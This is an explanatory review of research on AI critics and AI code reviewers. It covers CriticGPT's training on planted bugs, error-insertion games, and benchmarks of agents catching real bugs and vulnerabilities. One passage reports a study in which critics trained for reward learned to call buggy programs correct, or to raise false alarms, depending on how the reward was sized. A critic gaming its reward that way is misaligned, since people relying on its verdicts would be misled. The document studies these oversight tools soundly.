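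Pairs that differ only in style can teach a reward model to ignore style, but it also needs pairs with the same style and different facts to learn that one word can make a sentence false. One of RightDiff's four training sources does this with code, pairing working programs with copies that contain a planted bug. Chen and colleagues did not test how much that source contributed.

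## CriticGPT: training an AI critic on deliberately inserted bugs

An AI critic makes specific claims about where an answer goes wrong, and a human rater can check each one, whereas a reward model's score doesn't show where the errors are. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an early critic by Saunders and colleagues that pointed out flaws in summaries. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

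In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code. Their critic, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 generation and is now mainly of historical interest, but its training method is still relevant because researchers continue to train critics on deliberately inserted errors.

### Inserting a bug that a critic can miss

The researchers started with programming questions and answers from ChatGPT's training data. Contractors edited the code in the answers to insert subtle bugs. In the paper's illustration, the user wants a list of n empty lists. The first line below is correct, and the second is the altered version:

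```
return [[] for _ in range(n)]
return [[]] * n
```

Both results look the same when printed. But the second contains a single list repeated n times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them.

The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and tested the bug on an AI critic. The critic had to miss the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic caught it all three times, the contractor was supposed to insert a harder one. If a critic catches a certain bug with probability p, independently each time, the bug passes this test with probability 1 − p³. That is 27% for a bug the critic catches nine times in ten and 88% for one it catches half the time. The rule removes many easy bugs but keeps some that the critic usually finds.

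McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, but found it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also updated the contractors' critic twice, so some bugs had to get past ChatGPT and others past an early CriticGPT.

### Why a known bug makes critiques easier to rate

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained trivial or invented complaints, and gave it an overall rating.

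Critiques of unaltered code are harder to rate. A rater may not notice that every critique missed the worst problem, or may be unable to check an obscure objection, and so may choose the best-written critique. When raters know about a serious bug, they can check whether each critique mentions it. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained invented problems.

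Inserting bugs also made the training data more useful, because many ordinary answers contain no serious error. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people rated the critiques in that comparison.

### Training the critic and choosing the length of a critique

CriticGPT's training was ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers and a reward model based on the contractors' overall rankings.

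This made CriticGPT cautious. It invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but could also miss more natural bugs. The researchers therefore added a search procedure:

1. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote some of the code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program forces another quotation in each of these, samples four continuations of each, and again keeps the best two. It repeats this until it has completed four rounds in all.
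4. From the 28 critiques produced along the way, the program picks the one with the highest value of

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

Here rm_score is the reward model's score and num_highlights is the number of passages that the critique quotes. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has an rm_score of 1.0, while a second quotes five and has an rm_score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the first critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the second ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6.

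Developers can make critiques longer or shorter without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two to five quoted passages per critique, and used the one that averaged four for most results. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more trivial and invented complaints. They do not know which balance is best for training another model, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF for each setting.

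### Results on inserted bugs

For comparison, contractors also reviewed altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The paper plots these hit rates as bars without stating the values, but an appendix chart with an axis marked at 70% and 80% suggests that the AI critics' rates were roughly in that range. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

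McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors missed bugs, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes lacked necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. More time would not necessarily have made up for the missing knowledge. The researchers also note that these were typical contractors, and that some people could surely have beaten the models.

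The bug selection procedure probably did not favour the critics, since it removed bugs that a critic caught every time and had no equivalent rule for people. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on bugs of the same kind, but ChatGPT had no such training and still did better than the contractors.

The researchers also compared CriticGPT without the search procedure to ChatGPT at several model sizes. Larger models missed fewer bugs. From ChatGPT's trend, they estimated that it would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. The estimate is a rough extrapolation beyond the largest model they tested, and it applies only to inserted bugs.

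All the code in these tests contained a known bug, so the tests did not measure how often the critic reports bugs in correct programs. A critique could describe the real bug and still contain several false claims, which a person would have to identify.

### People and critics working together

In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often kept or deleted its comments but rarely added their own, much like the developers who started from GPT-4's reviews in Tufano's experiment.

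Teams of people working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT alone. The people helped mainly by removing false claims, so the teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, though still more than people alone. At similar coverage, the teams also made fewer trivial and invented complaints than CriticGPT alone, whatever its length setting.

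On natural bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unassisted people 62.8% of the time, so there is no sign that human editing improved the critiques overall. Removing false claims may still be worthwhile, because OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that raters sometimes labelled answers wrongly after reading about an invented bug.

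### How far the training carried over to natural bugs

The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down for a clear problem. On these, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, compared with more than 80% on inserted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's critiques 62.7% of the time. Both figures for natural bugs have a margin of error of roughly five or six points at the 95% confidence level, so both advantages are probably real.

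People found the natural bugs easier, which explains part of the drop. But CriticGPT also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search procedure, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, even though it was better on inserted ones. ChatGPT had received much more training, however. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, CriticGPT found more natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims, so what it learned from inserted bugs partly transferred to natural ones.

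Testing a critic only on bugs that people have noticed probably makes it look better than it is. For example, in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a 2026 test of code reviewers, the best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the code but 64.2% of those found later.

CriticGPT also found errors in ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

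The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so it does not mean that 24% of all the "flawless" answers were bad. The two percentages also differ for more than one reason. CriticGPT picked out suspicious answers and gave contractors an argument against them, and some contractors may have accepted a false claim.

The researchers also tested critiques on competition programming, where they could measure whether critiques helped people reach the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct and could not run either one. Critiques from an early critic, used without the search procedure, did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspect this was because they used far less computation on the critiques than on the solutions, having sampled many answers to find correct ones to these hard problems.

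### FindTheFlaws: detecting an error and identifying it

Like Mahmud's hardware reviewers, a critic may correctly call an answer wrong but object to the wrong part of it. To test for this, Recchia and colleagues built five datasets in which experts had identified or checked the errors. The datasets cover mathematics, science, medicine, code, and arguments about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban.

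The science dataset contains 191 difficult questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts rewrote most of them to make the errors more likely to fool a non-expert. The medical dataset contains errors that GPT-4 made naturally when answering exam questions. Clinicians explained what was wrong with its answers, spending a median of 29 minutes on each. The main results use 222 of these answers, 160 of them wrong.

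| | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Expert's error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Science, planted errors** | | | |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 41.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 34.1% | 41.0% |
| **Medicine, natural errors** | | | |
| o3-mini | 78.1% | 0% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8% | 4.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 1.6% | 30.2% |
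| One clinician | 44.4% | 8.1% | 34.4% |

In science, o3-mini rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but its account of the first error matched the expert's in only 61.8% of them. Some of this gap reflects disagreement about where an error begins. Even a model given both the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such, agreed with the experts only 73.8% of the time.

The models had lower hit rates in medicine, but they also rejected far fewer correct solutions there, which suggests a higher threshold for objecting. The lower hit rates therefore do not show that natural errors are harder to detect. GPT-4o's sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 in science and 2.1 in medicine, although the second figure is rough because only 62 of the medical answers were correct. The subject matter also differs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of planting errors.

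On code, the models were especially bad at finding the fault in explanations that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model found it in 23.6% of these explanations, and human programmers found it in 26.4%. A critic whose verdicts are right can therefore still give bad reasons that people and other models miss. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results are a reason to score a critic's explanations as well as its verdicts.

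### Inserted errors in later training

McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to insert bugs instead of paying people to do it. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics. One copy of a small model changes a correct step in a solution into a wrong one, and another copy, the critic, tries to detect the error. The critic gets a reward of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and its opponent gets the opposite reward.

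To confirm that a changed step was wrong, the researchers had a third model finish the solution several times from each version. They used the pair only if the model reached the right answer in at least 75% of attempts from the original step and in none from the changed one.

They then tested the critic on reasoning steps that people had labelled as right or wrong. Its average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on the ProcessBench test and from 54.9% to 60.5% on DeltaBench. On DeltaBench, its hit rate fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, but the average still rose because its false alarm rate fell even more, from 54.1% to 31.8%. The critic had also trained on natural errors before the game began, so the inserted errors supplemented human labels.

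The difficulty of the inserted errors mattered, as it had for CriticGPT. When the researchers added errors from a contest that the inserting model won 13.2% of the time, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. Accuracy reached 77.7% when they instead used errors from a contest against an older critic, where the inserting model won 32.5% of the time. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) describes a similar game that produced errors that were harder for other models to correct than errors produced by training without an opponent.

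In other experiments, skill at detecting inserted errors often transferred poorly to natural errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and small sudoku puzzles. Some solutions contained an inserted error, followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. On sudoku, one model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. The corresponding figures were 83% and 20% for another model on multiplication, and 100% and 78% in the best result.

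Missing types of error do not explain these drops, since in multiplication the program that inserted errors could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's own errors depend on their context. A model presumably writes a wrong digit where it assigns that digit a high probability, and it may assign a similar probability when checking the step. Randomly inserted errors are more likely to stand out, as Mahmud suggested of planted hardware bugs.

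The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one method transferred better. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning and started with natural errors, whereas Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate written corrections. An older study, *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022), also supports including natural errors. It reports that detectors trained on inserted bugs often scored above 90% in tests but had a precision below 10% on real software. Its remedy was to train them on inserted bugs first and real ones afterwards.

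Some of that collapse could be due to how rare bugs are in real software. If 1% of the items contain a bug, even a critic that catches 90% of the bugs and wrongly flags 10% of the clean items has a precision of only 8%.

### Catching more errors without inventing more

Rewarding a critic for finding errors may make it object more often without making it better at telling errors from correct work. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that checks its own reasoning as it writes. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of wrong steps it caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, with GPT-5-mini deciding which steps were wrong. But the published scores imply that the share of correct steps it accepted fell from 94% to roughly 82%. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes wrong steps from correct ones, was about 1.1 both times, so the reward mainly lowered its threshold for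 calling a step wrong.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) examined how the size of the reward affects this threshold. They trained two small models on short Python programs, half of which contained one planted bug, such as `n - 1` changed to `n - 2`. A model could call the program correct and receive a reward b without any check, or call it buggy, give an input that exposed the bug, and receive a reward r if a test confirmed it.

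If a model earns r for exposing a bug and succeeds with probability p, its attempts earn p × r on average, while calling the buggy program correct always earns b. Training should therefore favour looking for the bug when pr/b is above 1. One of the models started with p = 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. When pr/b was well below 1, the models learned to call buggy programs correct. When it was 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy.

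Those false alarms never earned a reward, because no input can expose a bug in a correct program. The models learned them anyway, because reinforcing the answer "buggy" on flawed programs also made the models more likely to give it on similar correct ones. At a ratio of 2, they recognised correct programs about as often as before training.

The best threshold also depends on who has to deal with the false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical deployment. Its successor at OpenAI can search the whole code base and run code. They want its comments to maximise

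P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here P(correct) is the chance that a comment is right, and each C is a benefit or cost. If catching a real bug saves 100 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage, a comment is worth making when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The researchers chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs so that developers would not start ignoring it. For automated checks when training code-writing models, they accept more false alarms to catch more errors.

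Another approach is to test each criticism before showing it to anyone. *CIVER* (2026) describes a system that edits the code and measures how a learned score changes. The score should change when an edit repairs the alleged defect and stay nearly the same after an unrelated edit. In the list example, restoring the original expression should change the score, but renaming the function should not. On matched pairs of defective and repaired code, the system told the two versions apart with 77% accuracy.

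## AI code reviewers tested on bugs from real project history

Deliberately inserted bugs can differ from the ones programmers make by accident, as the results for CriticGPT suggested. Software projects store every change to their code and much of the discussion around it, so researchers can trace a repaired bug back to the pull request that introduced it and give that request to an AI reviewer. In tests of this kind from 2026, reviewers caught from under 10% to about 80% of the known bugs. Much of that range comes from how the researchers chose the bugs and what they counted as a catch.

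### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests AI code reviewers on CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 bugs, 1,000 from 98 popular open-source projects and 800 from two private code bases at a large company. In half of the open-source cases, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the code's author fixed it before the merge. The researchers found these cases in review comments and used an AI model to discard comments about style, naming and other minor matters.

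The other half of the open-source bugs got past review and were reported and fixed later. To find the change that introduced each bug, the researchers ran `git blame`, a command that shows which change last touched each line, on the lines that the fix altered. The method is noisy because it can identify a change that only reformatted a line that was already wrong. An AI model therefore checked whether each identified change had caused the bug, and rejected 37% of them. The researchers then examined 40 finished tasks by hand and judged that 37 contained a real bug that a reviewer could have detected.

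The AI reviewers were agents that could search the code base, open files and run commands. Each received the project, the proposed change and its description, but no hint that the change contained a bug. It then listed its comments, most serious first. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether any comment identified the known bug, and their verdicts closely matched human verdicts on a sample of 40 reviews.

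### How many bugs the agents caught

Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models, caught 71.9% of the open-source bugs in its top five comments, at a cost of about $3 and ten minutes per review. That is the average of the 79.6% for bugs that people found before the merge and the 64.2% for those they found later. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7% overall. The published figures also show how the two models compare when a developer reads fewer comments:

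| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first comment | 36.2% | 42.3% |
| Caught in the first three | 46.9% | 63.3% |
| Caught in the first five | 47.7% | 71.9% |
| Comments per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |

Much of the improvement comes from Opus 5 writing nearly three times as many comments. If only the first comment counts, its lead shrinks from 24 points to six. The extra comments identified real bugs, so a team willing to read five comments benefits. But every task contained a bug, and the researchers did not check whether the remaining comments were right. Opus 5 may therefore have a lower threshold for commenting as well as being better at finding bugs.

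The researchers also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together catch 82.1%. The choice of tasks fixed the human rate at 50%, because half came from bugs that human reviewers had caught and half from bugs they had missed. The combined rate is the average of 100% on the first half and the agent's 64.2% on the second, so neither figure measures human skill. The 64.2% is more informative because it shows how often the agent caught known bugs that had escaped human review. Neither half includes bugs that nobody has found yet.

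People and agents tended to catch different bugs. People were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and agents at catching severe bugs and those that make software unreliable.

### Large changes and causes outside the diff

The researchers estimated how each feature of a change affected the odds of catching its bug, holding the other features constant. Increasing the number of changed lines by one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds by 0.59, which would lower an agent's chance of catching a bug from 72% to 60%. Agents also did worse when one change mixed source code, tests and configuration files. The size of the code base made no clear difference.

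When the change was itself a bug fix, the AI reviewers' odds of catching the bug were about half those for a new feature. The CRBugBench paper suggests that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook new problems it creates. Paul and colleagues found that human reviewers of Chromium OS were more likely to catch a vulnerability when the change was a bug fix. But the two studies looked at different kinds of bugs, so they do not establish a real difference between people and AI.

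Agents' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a running program. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company's private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. This partly explains why agents did worse on the private code, where hit rates fell by up to 25.5% (apparently percentage points).

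Visibility accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. The private code bases are also much larger, averaging over 100,000 source files compared with about 3,000 in the open-source projects, and reviewing them often takes knowledge that only the company has. Training data may also matter, because models cannot have been trained on the private code but may have been trained on the open-source projects and even the later fixes.

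Agents usually looked in the right place but often missed the bug. Six leading models opened the defective file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but they identified the known bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes the surrounding text misled them. In Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted the code. In Elasticsearch, a search engine, Opus 5 treated the defective line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

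### Running the code during review

An agent can run code to check what it does instead of trusting a comment, but agents in CRBugBench spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only about 8% running anything. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often, in 9.7% of turns, which helped it find a few bugs that other models missed. In reviewing Git Extensions, a graphical program for managing code, Opus 5 installed the development tools and built a small test that proved a library file was missing from the finished package. The researchers did not test whether making agents run more code would raise their hit rates.

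Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, looked more directly at what test results add. They had older or smaller models review patches that GPT-5.4 had written for open-source Python projects. Of 154 attempts, 101 failed the official tests, usually because the patch left something out. One patch was meant to make Django, a web framework, reject any value other than True or False in a certain type of database query. It relied on this condition:

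```
self.rhs not in (True, False)
```

Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so Django still accepted 1. The patch looked convincing because it changed the right part of the program and included a test.

Reviewers who saw only the patch missed most omissions. In a small sample, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with omissions. Reviewers became more suspicious when given an organised but unchecked summary of the requirements and possible gaps. With this summary, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches in the same sample but also 86% of the acceptable ones, a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.3.

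The researchers next gave the reviewers the official test results. Five of the six models improved on both rates, and two classified all 122 remaining patches correctly. Those two perfect scores are weak evidence of reviewing skill, because the same tests had defined which patches were correct, so a reviewer only had to repeat the result.

Developers usually have no such tests for new code, so Guo and colleagues also tried AI-written tests. They kept a test only if it failed on the unpatched code, which suggests that it checks the missing behaviour. Together with automatic checks for simple coding errors, this system rejected 76% of the defective patches and 66% of the acceptable ones. Most of the wrong rejections happened when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the reviewer had to decide alone. Running code therefore helps when a test covers the disputed behaviour, but such tests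 are still hard to write.

### Longer lists and more agents

The standard prompt in CRBugBench told agents to report only important problems. The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for a comprehensive list, and several arrangements in which one agent merged reviews written by others. Averaging the published results for the two kinds of open-source bugs gives these changes:

| | Model | Bugs caught in top five comments | Cost |
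|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | Claude Opus 4.8 | +5.8 points | 1.1 times |
| Comprehensive list | GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.3 points | 0.9 times |
| Comprehensive list | Claude Opus 5 | −0.8 points | 1.1 times |
| Three reviews by one model | GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.5 points | 3.6 times |
| Three reviews by different models | GPT-5.6 Sol and two others | +2.5 points | 3.5 times |
| Five reviews by one model | GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.7 points | 5.5 times |

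The new prompt improved two of these models with almost no downside, which suggests that they had been detecting bugs without reporting them. ProReviewer also detected some of the planted errors in scientific papers but left them out. The prompt did not improve Opus 5's top five, perhaps because the model already wrote long lists.

Combining reviews from different models worked no better than combining repeated reviews from one model. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, by contrast, running the same model again found no new errors, but running other models did. Litvak counted an error if any system mentioned it, whereas in this test an agent had to merge the reviews and may have dropped correct comments that only one reviewer made.

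Letting a model reason for longer also helped. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, caught about 36% of the bugs at its lowest reasoning setting and 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much.

### The right file and the wrong explanation

Commenting on a defective file is much easier than explaining the defect. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecPRBench, a test in which reviewers get credit only for explaining the defect. It contains 265 vulnerabilities from nine widely used projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. SecPRBench uses the full original change, including any unrelated edits. Many earlier tests instead created a vulnerable change by undoing a later fix, so the diff showed exactly where the flaw was.

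Each case also has a repaired version, which combines the original change with the later fix. To confirm most cases, the researchers ran the same attack on the code before the change, after it, and after the repair. The attack had to succeed on the changed code and fail on the other two versions. They settled 48 harder cases by human judgment. In seven of these, the change under review was itself a failed repair. One attempted fix in the database program SQLite, for example, checked for a header of 30 bytes when the code needed 46.

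The agents were told to look for security problems, an instruction that had greatly helped the human reviewers in Braz's experiment. To get credit, a report had to explain what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which protection is missing. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, first wrote down three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar ones. It then compared the report with those conditions and checked that the flaw was present in the code. A second AI judge agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on reports that contained at least one comment. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models tested, but switching judges changed only seven of its own 265 results.

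A flaw in Wasmtime shows why the explanation matters. Wasmtime runs programs in WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted code in isolation. These programs use tables, lists of references to functions and other objects. A program can define its own tables and import others, and Wasmtime numbers them in two ways. The module-level index counts all the tables, starting with the imported ones, while the defined-table index counts only those the program defines.

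The developers changed the code behind `table.fill`, an instruction that writes a value into part of a table, so that it expected the defined-table index. They updated Cranelift, one of Wasmtime's compilers, but forgot to update another, Winch, according to the note that accompanied the repair, Bytecode Alliance's *PR #13010 winch* (2026). Winch kept supplying the module-level index.

If a program imports one table and defines another, the defined table has module-level index 1 but defined-table index 0. Winch supplies 1, so Wasmtime looks for a second defined table, which does not exist. If the program had defined two tables, Wasmtime would have changed the wrong one. NVD's *CVE-2026-34946 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists both a crash of the host program and changes to the wrong table as outcomes.

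The faulty call is in code that the developers left unchanged, so every line in the diff can look correct. A reviewer has to find everything that calls the new code and notice that one caller still uses the old numbering. SecPRBench gives credit for a report that explains this mismatch, but not for a general warning that the index might be out of range, even if the warning names the right call.

By this standard, hit rates ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were close enough to Grok that the differences could be due to chance. All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one.

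In 68% of the misses, the agent commented on a file that held the flaw but described a different problem. In another 22% it opened a file that held the flaw but reported nothing, and in 9% it commented only on other files. One nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. All eight agents commented on the right file, but four said the program failed to free the memory, and the three GPT models called the line a logic error. A developer who believed the first four might have added code to free the memory, which would not have removed the dangling pointer.

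Agents explained 73.1% of the memory-safety flaws, such as writing past the end of a buffer, but only 51.5% of the logic errors. They also did worse when the cause was spread over more files, explaining 69.6% of the flaws that involved one file and 38.5% of those that involved five or more. The drop remained when Yang and colleagues compared changes of similar size, so size alone does not explain it.

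Two systems designed for security review had opposite effects on hit rates. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's hit rate from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing, and it cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 cases it completed, at about ten times the median cost. It also increased comments per review from 2.5 to 8.4. It found six flaws that none of the eight models had found alone, but its reports on those six contained 14 to 32 comments each.

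### Results on the repaired versions

A reviewer that understands a flaw should stop reporting it after the repair. The judge credited no report on a repaired version with detecting the original flaw, but the agents may still have raised false alarms. A report earned credit only if it described the flaw and the code still contained it, so on a repaired version, an agent that wrongly reported the old flaw would get the same verdict as one that noticed the repair.

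The number of comments gives a little more information:

| | Flaws explained | Comments per flawed version | Comments per repaired version | Repaired versions with any comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | 3.0 | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | 2.7 | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | 3.4 | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 92.8% |
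| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Security | 47.5% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 54.3% |

Anthropic's harness averaged 6.2 comments on repaired versions. Most agents wrote somewhat fewer comments after the repair, though the changes for Sonnet 5 and MiniMax M3 could be due to chance.

Scoring reviewers by location, which counts a flaw as detected if they name a file involved in it, would barely distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code. When the eight models commented on a repaired version, they named a file involved in the original flaw 92.3% of the time. Location scoring would count the flaw as detected in 74.9% of all repaired versions. The published counts imply a rate of about 88% on the flawed versions, assuming that correct explanations also named one of those files. Treating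 74.9% as the false alarm rate and 88% as the hit rate gives a d′ of about 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that agents responded to the repair when they had understood the flaw. When the report on a flawed version contained a single comment, the report on the repaired version was empty in 44% of cases if that comment was correct, but in only 16% if it was wrong.

The comments that remained after a repair are not necessarily false, because the code may contain other problems. For example, one repair in OpenSSL made the program reject a value too long for its buffer. GLM 5.3 then reported that a value too short would leave part of the buffer unset. The judge correctly treated this as a different claim, which does not settle whether it is true. To measure false alarms about the original flaw, a judge would have to check only whether the reviewer still reports it. Yang and colleagues describe this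 test and have published the reports, so other researchers could run it.

### Why another test found only a third of the defects

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower hit rates. Their best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, detected about 33% of known defects. The test's 174 tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of reported problems in open-source Python projects and the code that fixed them. In one task, Django's code for turning web addresses into links had to remove punctuation from the end of an address. The code counted characters with "<" written as a single character, but used that count to cut a version with "<" written as "&lt;", which left stray letters outside the link.

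The models were older than the best ones in CRBugBench and had less access to the project. They saw the pull request's diff and description but could not open other files or run code. The bugs were also harder on average, because users had reported them after the merge, whereas human reviewers had already caught half of the open-source bugs in CRBugBench. Claude Opus 4.6, which is only slightly newer than GPT-5.2, caught 36.4% of the bugs in CRBugBench that were found later. This comparison removes most of the apparent disagreement between the two tests.

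Some of the tasks may also be impossible, because the pull request blamed for a defect may not have caused it. An AI model first judged from the problem report and the fix whether an earlier change might have caused the defect. The researchers then used `git blame` to look for that change and kept the defects that led to a single pull request, so the model made its judgment without seeing the pull request. One task attributes a crash in Django's database code to a pull request that may have been a broad stylistic rewrite, which touched the faulty line without causing the fault. The evidence is an agent's comment on a different file, which mentions newer syntax "used throughout this PR". CRBugBench's additional check, which rejected 37% of such pairs of defects and pull requests, was meant to remove cases like this.

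### Useful comments that miss the defect

Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, detected 8.1% of the defects in this test, yet the judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. The figures can differ this much because a comment counts as useful if it makes any valid point, even if it misses the known defect. For example, if a tool writes one comment on each of 100 changes, and eight comments identify the known defect, 70 make some other valid suggestion and 22 are wrong or irrelevant, then the tool detects 8% of the defects and 78% of its comments are useful.

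The standard for usefulness was also lenient, because judges were told to count a comment as valid unless it was really annoying or unhelpful. Three AI judges rated 58%, 78% and 98% of Gemini's comments useful, although the detection rates they gave it were all between 7.5% and 8.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, stricter wording cut the share of GPT-5.2's comments rated useful from 82% to 38%, while the detection rate changed by half a percentage point.

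Precision is hard to interpret here as well, because each task has only one known defect. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the test, in which only 3% to 5% of comments identified that defect. GPT-5.2's figures imply about 7.6 comments per change, so even if exactly one comment per change named the defect, precision would be only 13%.

The two versions also report opposite results on whether pushing an agent to find more bugs produces more noise. In both, GPT-5.2 reread the change to look for bugs it had missed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as judge. The detection rate rose similarly, from 27.0% to 32.8% in the first version and from 26.4% to 32.2% in the second. The useful share of comments fell from 84% to 66% in the first version but rose from 82% to 90% in the second.

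## AI graders checking mathematical proofs with one wrong step

A reviewer can run a doubtful program, but a mathematical proof written in ordinary language has to be read. Its steps build on one another, so a single false one can leave the conclusion without support. Here is a short proof that the square root of 4 is irrational, meaning that it does not equal any fraction of whole numbers:

1. If the square of a whole number is divisible by 4, the number itself is divisible by 4.
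2. Suppose √4 = a/b, a fraction in lowest terms. Then a² = 4b².
3. So a² is divisible by 4. By step 1, a is divisible by 4, so a = 4c for some whole number c.
4. Then 16c² = 4b², so b² = 4c². By step 1, b is also divisible by 4.
5. So a/b was not in lowest terms, which contradicts step 2. Therefore √4 is irrational.

In fact √4 is 2. The only false step is the first, since the square of 2 is divisible by 4 but 2 is not. Replacing 4 with 2 and 16 with 4 gives the standard proof that √2 is irrational, because step 1 holds for prime numbers.

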